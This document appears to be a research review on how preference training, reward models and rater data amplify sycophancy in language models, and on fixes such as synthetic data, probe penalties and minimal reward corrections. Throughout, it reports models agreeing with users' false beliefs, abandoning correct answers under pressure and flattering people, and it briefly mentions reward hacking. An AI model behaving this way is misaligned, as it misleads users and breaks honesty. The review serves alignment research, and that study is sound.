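In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training against a reward model makes a policy more sycophantic. They consider prompts where the user signals a false belief and classify each answer as agreeing with the belief or correcting it.

The optimal policy under a KL penalty reweights the reference policy's answers by exp(score / τ). Write w for 1/τ, the weight on the reward, so a larger w means stronger optimisation. For any prompt,

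change in rate of agreement = covariance(agreement, exp(w × score)) / average of exp(w × score)

Agreement is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correction, and we calculate both the covariance and the average over the reference policy's answers. Training makes the policy more sycophantic exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning agreeing answers tend to have larger values of exp(w × score) than corrections do.

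Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction in 62% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing answer's score is higher by ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. Let all corrections score 0 and all agreeing answers score 0.5, and suppose the reference policy agrees 30% of the time. With a reward weight w of 2, exp(w × score) is 2.72 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections. Its average under the reference policy is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.52, and its covariance with agreement is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) = 0.36. The rate of agreement rises by 0.36/1.52, or 24 percentage points, to 54%.

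With a weight of 8, the policy agrees 96% of the time and gives the correction only 4% of the time, although raters preferred the correction in 38% of comparisons. The table shows the same calculation for other starting points.

| Reward weight | Reference policy agrees 2% | Reference policy agrees 30% | Reference policy agrees 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 41% | 94% |
| 2 | 5% | 54% | 96% |
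| 4 | 13% | 76% | 99% |
| 8 | 53% | 96% | almost 100% |

A mild preference for agreement does little harm under weak optimisation if the model initially corrects the user almost every time. It also raises the agreement rate by only a few percentage points if the model already agrees nearly every time, because the rate cannot rise much further.

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores. In this example, best-of-4 sampling agrees unless all four answers are corrections, so it agrees 76% of the time. The result would be the same if raters preferred agreement in only 50.1% of comparisons, as long as the reward model had learned that difference.

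### Average scores and extreme scores

Real answers of each kind vary in quality and score. With weak optimisation, the direction of change depends on the mean reward gap:

mean reward gap = average score of agreeing answers − average score of corrections

A positive gap means that a little optimisation increases sycophancy. Stronger optimisation can increase it even when the gap is negative, if a few agreeing answers score very highly. Suppose that corrections all score 0, while 95% of agreeing answers score −0.5 and the other 5% are charming enough to score 2. The mean reward gap is −0.375. If the reference policy agrees 30% of the time, a reward weight of 1 lowers this to 29%, but a weight of 2 raises it to 57% because the policy moves towards the charming answers.

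These charming answers make up only 1.5% of the reference policy's outputs, so their high scores could come from a shortage of comparisons or from raters liking their charm.

### Why more data may not remove the preference

To connect the scores to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Comparisons of two corrections can show which correction is better, but not whether correcting is better than agreeing. For each mixed pair, take the proportion of raters who prefer the agreeing answer and convert it to log-odds:

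mixed-pair bias = average of ln(P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correction wins))

If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the mixed-pair bias equals the mean reward gap. It is 0.49 in the 62% example.

The average log-odds can favour corrections even when agreeing answers win most votes, because one strongly preferred correction can outweigh many narrow losses. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth correction explains the mistake so well that they prefer it 99% of the time. The agreeing answer then wins 54% of all comparisons. But the mixed-pair bias, which averages the log-odds, is 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09, so weak optimisation would reduce sycophancy.

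Shapira and colleagues assume that developers know exactly how often raters prefer each answer and can fit any scores. These assumptions rule out sparse data and a poor reward model as causes of sycophancy, so any remaining mean reward gap must come from the raters.

More data reduces uncertainty about the raters' preference but doesn't change the preference. If the true gap between two answers is 0.49, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.36 to 0.62 with 1,000 mixed comparisons of those answers, and about 0.48 to 0.50 with 100,000.

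Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive mixed-pair bias still produces a positive mean reward gap when raters don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, as long as the fitted model's average error on mixed pairs is small enough. If all the probabilities lie between 20% and 80% and the bias is 0.49, the result holds for an average error of up to just under 8 percentage points.

This is a sound argument that raters' preferences can cause sycophancy no matter how much data the raters provide. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens in real systems.

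### How real reward models score agreement

Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistake to factual questions, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they told a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They then scored all 128 with several public reward models.

On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged a previous answer instead of suggesting a wrong one.

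They then tested whether this tilt predicted the effect of optimisation. They sorted the prompts by the direction of the tilt, drew answers from a different model that had no preference training, and applied best-of-N sampling. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the theory's account of optimisation and could help explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results.

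The experiment is much weaker evidence about the raters. These reward models learned from finite data, so their tendency to reward agreement could reflect what raters preferred, or it could be an error that better data would correct. A reward model might fail to identify the right answer, or might score agreeing answers higher for another reason, such as a warmer tone. Shapira and colleagues' experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and their theory assumes that reward modelling does not fail in these ways, but they conclude that sycophancy appears to be a feature of the preference distribution and not a failure of reward modelling.

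The reward models favoured the agreeing answers on only 30% to 40% of prompts. A reward model whose scores were unrelated to agreement or truth would favour them on about half, which suggests that these models usually favour correction. Even so, a reinforcement-learning version of the model was more sycophantic than the version before it. This is consistent with the theory, because a few prompts with large score gaps or very high-scoring flattery can outweigh many with a small tilt towards correction.

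To isolate the rater's effect, researchers need to change only what the rater rewards. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, did this with an AI judge in place of human raters. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on the same prompts but gave the judge different scoring instructions for each copy. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, one set of instructions emphasised the value and another emphasised its opposite. To emphasise social harmony, they instructed the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

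After 1,000 training steps, models wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time when the judge favoured the value and 36.9% when it favoured the opposite. The first rate was higher for all 20 values. The difference grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, as we would expect if optimisation amplifies the judge's preference.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the 20 values because they were likely to have this effect. Another 20 values, chosen at random, produced differences in both directions. The experiment shows that changing a judge's preference can change sycophancy even when the prompts stay the same, but not how strongly human raters prefer agreement.

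### How missing data could teach a model to agree

A defender of the data explanation could reply to Shapira and colleagues that preference data may contain few mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with a mistake and the other corrects it. Only these pairs can teach a reward model how the two kinds of answer compare. If the reference policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time and developers draw both answers from it, 42% of pairs on prompts with such a belief are mixed. If one prompt in 50 contains a false belief, about 8 in every 1,000 comparisons are mixed. That number falls to about 2 if the policy agrees 95% of the time.

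If prompts where the user is wrong were merely rare, the reward model's scores on them would be noisy but not biased towards agreement. But the reward model also learns from prompts where the user is right, and agreeing is usually better there. Suppose that 95 out of 100 comparisons between an agreeing and a disagreeing answer concern true claims, and that raters always choose the accurate answer. A reward model that simply rewards agreement will predict 95 of the 100 choices correctly, and to do better it has to distinguish false claims from true ones. Optimising against this reward model would produce a sycophantic assistant even though the raters made no mistakes.

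The missing data would be comparisons in which the user is wrong, and randomly sampling ordinary conversations would add these only slowly.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for signs of both explanations in three datasets of human preferences. Chatbot Arena contains votes by real users on an open website. In hh-rlhf, which Sharma and colleagues also used, crowdworkers chose answers as if they had written the requests. Community Alignment, from a project designed to study different values, contains choices by people in five countries. The researchers used a language model to rate how strongly each answer agreed with the user and to assess whether the user's claim was valid.

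In the table, each number after the first row is the percentage of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with equally agreeable answers | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
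| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

A pair can teach a reward model about agreement only if one answer agrees with the user more than the other. In hh-rlhf, about 60% of pairs differed in this way, so a general shortage of informative pairs is not a good explanation for sycophancy there. The dataset could still have too few pairs about false claims.

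The positive numbers for valid claims fit the missing-data explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model a broader link between agreement and reward. But in Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was strongest for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, which suggests that raters' preferences are the cause instead.

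These differences don't measure only what raters think of agreement, because the answers also differed in other ways. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually came from different models, and the more agreeable model may have written better. The audit also didn't train any models on the three datasets, so it can't show how much sycophancy each would cause. It does show that whether raters prefer more or less agreeable answers, and how strongly, depends on the dataset.

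### Raters who judge answers to their own prompts

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer an answer that agrees with the user over a true one. Raters may find agreement kinder or more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the belief and choose the answer that agrees with them. The second reason should matter most when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, since someone who asks why vaccines cause autism probably believes that they do.

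The researchers therefore conjecture that training on judgements by the prompt's author produces more sycophantic models than training on judgements by independent raters. If they are right, developers could reduce sycophancy by changing who judges, without changing the prompts or answers. Shapira and colleagues also cite OpenAI's account of a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term preference signals but did not separate the two reasons.

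The three datasets do not test the conjecture properly. Chatbot Arena's voters, who were judging their own conversations, showed the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims, but the preference for agreement across all claims was stronger in hh-rlhf. The datasets also differ in their topics, models, instructions and raters. A fair test would give the same response pairs to the people who wrote the prompts and to independent raters, then train a reward model on each set of choices.

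### Sycophancy before preference training

Raters' preference for agreement can explain only the sycophancy that preference training adds, and researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how much models have before that training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that large base models, which had only learned to predict text, already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this. In 2023, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated part of the test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. The same year, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's larger PaLM base models, and found that training on instructions increased it.

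Studies from 2026 also conflict. One found that small base models abandoned their answers about half the time when a user challenged them. Another concluded that base models "barely cave", and a third concluded that the tendency to give way to challenges grows mainly during preference training.

Yao and colleagues argue that these studies measured different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. They measured how far ahead the model's own answer was before the user suggested another, and how much the suggestion reduced that lead, rather than only counting changed answers. A suggestion that reduces the lead by 2 points changes the answer if the lead was 1, but not if it was 4. A model that changes its answers less often may therefore just be more confident, and still give the user's opinion as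 much weight as before.

When the suggestion came before the question, every base model gave it some weight, and more when it came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. This ranking mostly remained after later training. But mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Much of the apparent deference in base models may therefore be a tendency to repeat whatever appears in the prompt.

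Giving way in conversation had a different origin. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, but every model with further training gave them up more often than its base model. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only on example answers gave way most, and preference training then made this less frequent. In the OLMo 2 family, models gave way more often after each training stage. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce this kind of sycophancy.

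In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open model families. Their three tests check whether the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it agrees with the user's stated opinions, and whether it flatters people who ask for personal advice. The numbers are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

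| Test and model | Base model | After training on example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer: SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Abandons correct answer: OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Abandons correct answer: Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with opinions: SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Agrees with opinions: OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
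| Agrees with opinions: Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Flatters in advice: SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Flatters in advice: OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Flatters in advice: Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Flattering advice changed most during the earlier training on example answers. In OLMo 3, agreement with opinions rose most in the last stage, which used verifiable rewards and no preference data.

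The high rates at which base models abandoned correct answers may not contradict Yao and colleagues' results, because the two studies used different tests. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection to a multiple-choice answer, while Yang and colleagues used written answers and up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with arguments and citations. Yang and colleagues also had to filter out many malformed replies from base models.

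Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. That seems right for these models, but a real preference for agreement can produce only a small change in percentage points. When Tülu 3's agreement with opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0%, the odds of agreement roughly doubled. With a reward weight of 2, a rater preference for agreement in 59% of comparisons would be enough to produce that change.

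The preference data also favoured agreement. Yang and colleagues identified a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. In all three families, winning answers lay further in the agreeing direction, on average, than losing ones. But the example answers used in the earlier training stage had similar average values along this direction, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them.

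Raters' preferences may also have reached these models indirectly. Developers used more advanced models, which had already gone through preference training, to write many of the example answers. A model that imitates those answers can learn their flattery without being trained on any comparisons. Yang and colleagues could not measure this because the more advanced models' training records are not public.

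## Do added examples or penalties reduce sycophancy?

If models are sycophantic because their training data has too few examples of users being wrong, adding such examples should make them less sycophantic. The improvement should also carry over to conversations unlike the added ones.

But a fix that works is only limited evidence of what caused the sycophancy. In most of these experiments, a rule or an answer key determines the right answer, so the new data both fills a gap and replaces human raters' preferences. To separate the two effects, developers would have to ask the original raters to judge the new examples. This might work for easy misconceptions, where the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study usually preferred an explained correction to a sycophantic answer.

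### Examples where the user's opinion is irrelevant

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, made an early attempt to reduce sycophancy with added examples, using Google's Flan-PaLM models, which have 8 billion to 540 billion parameters. They turned 17 public language datasets into true and false claims, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. Each prompt introduced a user who agreed or disagreed with the claim, and the model had to say whether the claim was true. The user's opinion was unrelated to the correct answer, so a model that simply agreed with the user would often be wrong.

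The researchers first removed the claims that each model got wrong when no user gave an opinion. If a model can't classify a claim as true or false, the correct answer looks random to it, and training on that claim may teach it to guess rather than to ignore the user's opinion. With this filter, the 62-billion-parameter model rejected false sums almost perfectly after training, even when the user endorsed them, whereas its behaviour was erratic without the filter.

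After training, the models repeated users' opinions 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions with no correct answer, such as political ones. The three larger models also stopped agreeing with obviously false sums, although the new data contained no mathematics. The smallest model, however, began to agree with every false sum. Scores on two general tests of knowledge and reasoning did not fall.

The transfer to other opinion questions may have been narrower than the averages suggest. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) reports that sycophancy fell by 20% on survey questions about language processing but did not improve on philosophy or politics. A 20% fall on one of three tests averages to about 7%, within the range that Wei and colleagues reported. Their training prompts featured professors of linguistics, so they resembled the language-processing survey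 more than the other two.

These experiments also provide little evidence about preference data. Google had trained Flan-PaLM to follow instructions, not to maximise a reward learned from comparisons, so the sycophancy that the added examples reduced had another source. The models rejected the false sums when no user endorsed them, so they needed to learn when to ignore a user's opinion, not more facts about arithmetic.

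### Newer data and harder tests

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) automated the search for missing examples. The system starts with one example of a failure, proposes categories of prompts that might cause similar failures, and writes new prompts for each category, taking earlier results into account. Ten rounds produced about 2,200 prompts. For sycophancy, most were conversations in which the model gives a correct answer and the user rejects it. A3 set aside some categories to test whether any improvement carried over to them.

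A 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained on this data was sycophantic on 5.3% of the prompts in those categories. The improvement extended to prompts that A3 did not write, although the model was still sycophantic on 42.0% of the prompts in Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, down from 68.0%. Its scores on two difficult knowledge tests changed by no more than the margin of error.

The same team also trained Qwen on Wei and colleagues' data, and Qwen became more sycophantic on both A3's tests and an outside benchmark. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the team used training settings chosen for A3's data and does not mention filtering out claims that Qwen did not know. Still, the result shows that a dataset that helps one model can harm another.

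A3 also helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 much less, reducing its failure rate by a little over 2%. This model easily lost other abilities during training. Its score on one knowledge test fell from 46% to 12% with the settings that suited Qwen. To prevent this, A3 filled 85% of the training mix with ordinary examples, which left little room for the new ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding the new examples to the original training data instead of retraining a finished model.

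Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, searched much more widely. They asked AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to invent training methods against ten failures, including sycophancy. Each method had to train a small model in about 30 minutes on one processor, without using text from a stronger model. The agents tried 221 methods against sycophancy on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5.

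Each method was judged by how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closed. The best method against sycophancy closed 26% of the gap, the lowest of the best results for the ten failures, compared with 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking. Four ideas from experienced human researchers closed at most 12% of the gap for sycophancy, but the researchers had no chance to revise them after seeing results.

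The 26% is a geometric mean of results on three benchmarks, so it could hide large differences between them. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on the third would also get 26%.

About 98% of the agents' methods followed Wei and colleagues' approach, except that the model learned from non-sycophantic answers it had written itself. The best method also reduced sycophancy on a benchmark the agents never saw, which involved false premises and repeated pressure from the user. The improvement held for a model twice as large and in conversations where another AI model invented new situations to provoke sycophancy.

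A second search by Chen and colleagues showed that a method can raise the score on such a benchmark without changing the model's behaviour much. This search allowed only methods that an AI judge considered novel. The best one closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% for the best method in the unrestricted search. But in the invented conversations it was more sycophantic than the unrestricted method and barely better than the untrained model.

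Larger training sets did not produce better scores in these searches. This is some evidence that the problem is not simply a shortage of examples, although the methods also differed in other ways.

Other evidence suggests that the models often have the right answer and abandon it under pressure. A research proposal that Chen and colleagues reprint describes a 2025 experiment by Irpan and colleagues, who trained a 2-billion-parameter model to give the same answer with and without pressure from the user. Its score for avoiding sycophancy rose from 48.9 to about 62, with almost no change in general knowledge. When they instead copied the model's internal activity from a neutral prompt into its processing of a prompt with pressure, its resistance to pressure rose from 49% to 86%. So the model already had at least some of the knowledge it needed to answer honestly.

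### When the user is right

Training against sycophancy can teach a model to contradict users who are right. A model that never changes its answer would pass any test in which the user is always wrong, but it would also reject valid corrections.

Wei and colleagues did not rule out that their models had learned to disagree automatically. Their test with sums contained only false statements, so a model that disagreed with everything would have scored 100%. They tried adding correct sums, but the models could not reliably recognise these as correct even when no user gave an opinion. But the training data included users who were right as well as users who were wrong, which should have discouraged automatic disagreement.

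A3 tests for over-correction by including conversations in which the user corrects a wrong answer from the model, and the model should accept the correction. In the held-out categories, the trained Qwen model wrongly resisted only 1.1% of the time. With Llama, this error rate fell by 6%, and sycophancy also fell slightly. General stubbornness would have raised the error rate, so Llama must have become better at telling good objections from bad ones.

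This is encouraging, but the figures come from conversations that A3 generated. The AI judge that graded the answers also had instructions describing a good response to each prompt. Writing such instructions requires knowing who is right, which is much harder for the restaurant investment than for a question about chemistry.

Training a model to give the same answer under pressure similarly risks teaching it to defend its mistakes when the original answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues cite later work finding that this kind of training can reinforce a model's existing bad tendencies. Their own tests of general ability would not detect over-correction, because they cover exam questions, arithmetic and following instructions, not disagreements with a user. The tests were also too small to detect most moderate losses. Scores for following instructions fell after training against each of the ten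 failures, but a method failed the check only if a score dropped by roughly 11 to 13 points.

### Subtracting agreement from the reward

Developers can also leave the preference data alone and change the reward. Papadatos and Freedman used

new reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sycophancy score comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the reward model's internal activity. They trained the probe on answers labelled as sycophantic or not, then used it on a reward model with 13 billion parameters. They chose λ so that, across different answers to the same prompt, the penalty typically varied three-quarters as much as the original reward.

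The test of the new reward used a language model's feedback on 300 poems. The user claimed to like the poem in some prompts, claimed to dislike it in others, and gave no opinion in the rest. For each stated opinion, the test measured how often the feedback was more positive than when the user gave no opinion. The difference between these two rates is zero for a model that ignores the user's opinion and 100 percentage points for one that always follows it.

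They then applied best-of-N sampling with up to 32 answers. The difference grew with N under the original reward and shrank under the new one. The reward model's internal activity therefore contained information that could be used to identify sycophancy, even though its original score rewarded it. The experiment does not show whether the feedback became more accurate, because a model that praised every poem equally would get a perfect result. Papadatos and Freedman leave the effect on performance to future work and warn that probes can be unreliable.

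### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing sycophancy. Among all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the reference policy does, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would produce. They prove that there is exactly one such policy, and that developers can obtain it by subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with the false belief:

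penalty = max(0, (1/w) × ln(E_agree / E_correct))

Here w is the weight on the reward, as in the previous section. E_agree is the average of exp(w × score) over the reference policy's agreeing answers, and E_correct is the same average over its corrections. If E_agree is smaller than E_correct, training would not increase sycophancy on that prompt, so the penalty is zero.

In the example where every agreeing answer scored 0.5 and every correction scored 0, the penalty is 0.5 at any weight. This cancels the advantage of agreeing, so the policy continues to agree 30% of the time.

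When answers vary more in score, the smallest penalty needed depends on the weight. In the previous section's other example, corrections score 0, most agreeing answers score −0.5, and the 5% of agreeing answers that are especially charming score 2. The table gives the smallest penalty at each weight, again for a reference policy that agrees 30% of the time.

| Reward weight | Agreement without penalty | Smallest penalty | Agreement with penalty | Charming share of agreeing answers |
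|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 0 | 29% | 39% |
| 2 | 57% | 0.56 | 30% | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 1.25 | 30% | almost 100% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 1.63 | 30% | almost 100% |

A penalty that is right for one strength of optimisation can be much too small for another. If a developer kept the penalty at 0.56 and raised the weight from 2 to 4, the policy would agree 87% of the time. The penalty also limits only how often the policy agrees. With a weight of 4, nearly all the remaining agreement is the charming kind, which may well be more persuasive than the agreement it replaced.

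The correction also does not remove sycophancy that the model had before preference training, which includes most of the flattery that Yang and colleagues measured in personal advice.

To use the correction, a developer has to know which users hold false beliefs. Suppose the developer instead applied the 1.25 penalty to agreeing answers on every prompt. When the user is right, agreeing answers score 1 and disagreeing answers score 0 before the penalty. If the reference policy agrees 70% of the time on such a prompt, ordinary training with a weight of 4 would raise that to 99%, but training with the penalty would lower it to 46%. The model would then contradict correct users more often than it did before training.

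A separate penalty for every prompt would also require a lot of resources and might not work on new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore propose a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which keeps sycophancy from rising on average but allows it to rise on some of them. Both versions need a detector that recognises agreement. People often imply their views, and a model can endorse them through what it emphasises, so any detector will make mistakes that a policy could learn to exploit. Agreement could then return in a form the detector misses, much as new habits appeared when Baldo and colleagues penalised old ones.

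Shapira and colleagues have not tested their correction in training. They cite the experiment on poems as support for a single penalty, but that experiment used a hand-chosen penalty and dealt with matters of taste, where no belief was false. It supports penalising sycophancy in general but does not test their formula.

### Written principles and AI judges

If human raters prefer agreement, developers could replace the raters' choices with written rules, or with the judgements of an AI model that applies those rules. Shapira and colleagues argue that their analysis supports this, because the reward would no longer reflect the raters' biases. They report no experiment comparing the two kinds of feedback.

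An AI judge may have its own biases. The reward model in the poem experiment learned from both human and synthetic preferences, and optimising for it still increased sycophancy. The Claude 2 reward model also learned partly from AI judgements and favoured some sycophantic answers. Neither case shows whether the sycophancy came from the human or the AI judgements.

The content of the principles also affects sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' AI judge made models more sycophantic when its instructions favoured values such as supportiveness. A principle that promotes kindness but omits accuracy could therefore reproduce the bias developers wanted to remove.

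One experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to replacing human preferences. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on simulated conversations covering all ten failures, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. By comparison, Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 preference pairs.

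This suggests that a small amount of well-chosen data can fix much of the problem without new human comparisons. But the result combines ten failures, so it doesn't show how much sycophancy fell. The 65% is also probably somewhat too high, because the search used the same kind of simulated conversation to choose the best attempt and to score it.

### How sycophantic are current models?

Cheng and colleagues compared leading models with humans, and their results suggest that sycophancy remains common. But the rate depends heavily on the test. In 2023, Wei and colleagues saw no significant sycophancy in preliminary tests of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, while Sharma and colleagues found it in OpenAI's assistants.

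Developers also report their own tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution that a system card is good evidence of how a company tested its model, but not independent evidence that the model is safer than others. They also note that sycophancy varies with the task, the preference data and the training method. A lower sycophancy rate in one company's system card than in another's may therefore reflect an easier test.

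## Whose judgements does preference data leave out, and over what time span?

Adding examples and penalties does not change the human judgements already in the preference data. Developers could instead change who judges the answers, under what conditions, or how long after the conversation.

### Different people prefer different models

Many preference datasets come from small groups of crowdworkers or technology enthusiasts and record little about them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from a wider group and linked each rating to a profile of the rater. Participants wrote their own prompts, received answers from up to four models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

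The ranking of the 21 models depended on who rated them. Compared with their overall ranks, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. The ranking also depended on the topic. Zephyr, an open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when participants could ask about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

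The choice of raters also affects which prompts a dataset contains. Older participants asked about elections and travel more than younger ones did, and people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. A dataset with few older raters will therefore lack some of their prompts as well as their judgements. But participants also disagreed about answers to the same prompt, such as "Does God exist?"

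Some of these differences are probably due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 100 participants, support was spread fairly evenly over the top ten models, so a sample of that size is often too small to identify the most popular one. A developer can therefore have too few raters even when it has many comparisons.

Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew groups from UK and US samples that roughly matched the census, let each group pick its favourite model, and measured how well that model suited other people. Small groups more often chose models that suited the population badly. Groups of men tended to choose models that suited other people less well. Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better than representative groups for the US population as a whole but worse for people who were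 not white, a loss that a developer looking only at the average would miss.

No model suited most people. Even the most popular one in the US sample received the top rating only 45% of the time when it was among the opening answers.

Kirk and colleagues studied existing models and did not train new ones on different groups' ratings, so they did not measure how much the choice of raters changes a trained model. PRISM's participants all spoke English, and a disproportionate number were white, Western and educated.

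### Pooling two groups into one reward

Even if preference data includes every group, the resulting reward may not serve any of them. Suppose a chatbot is asked how a blood-thinning drug works, and half the raters are patients and half are doctors. The chatbot can give a plain explanation, a technical one, a muddled mixture of the two, or a suggestion to ask a pharmacist. Each rater always chooses the answer that is worth more to them, and raters compare every pair of answers equally often.

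| Answer | Value to patients | Value to doctors | Average value | Comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| Technical explanation | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| Mixture | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 67% | 0.53 |
| Ask a pharmacist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 33% | −0.53 |

The mixture gets the highest score because it is everyone's second choice. A policy that maximises the score will always give the mixture, so everyone receives an answer worth 0.2. Always giving the plain explanation would be worth 0.5 on average. If the chatbot knew whether the user was a patient or a doctor, it could give everyone an answer worth 1.

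Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for missing information that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's profession. They prove that a reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that raters prefer an answer to each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can represent any set of scores, so the result does not depend on sparse data or a poor fit.

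Borda count is also a voting rule, and it has some odd properties. In the example, the mixture wins only because the data includes the suggestion to ask a pharmacist, which nobody would choose. Without it, the other three answers would tie. Raters can also gain by lying. If the doctors pretended to prefer asking a pharmacist to the mixture, all four answers would tie, and a random choice among them would be worth 0.325 on average to each group, up from 0.2.

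Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which slightly helps the majority but badly harms students who need the money.

Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and mentioning the grant makes the answer 1 unit less valuable to each of them. If it makes the answer 10 units more valuable to each low-income user, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. If it adds only 2 units, the average is −0.4. Raters would make the same choices in both cases, with 80% against mentioning the grant and 20% for it, so the comparisons cannot show whether mentioning it does more good than harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove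 that, even with unlimited data, every method that learns from comparisons alone will rank some answers wrongly by average value in some such case.

In this example, the raters represent the users perfectly, but the data doesn't record how much each answer matters to each person. PRISM's sliders are one way to record this, although Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings. A developer could also give the reward model information about the user, so that it doesn't have to give an answer the same score for everyone.

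Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model trained on pooled judgements still ranks answers correctly by average value if the differences between raters amount to the same kind of random noise on every answer.

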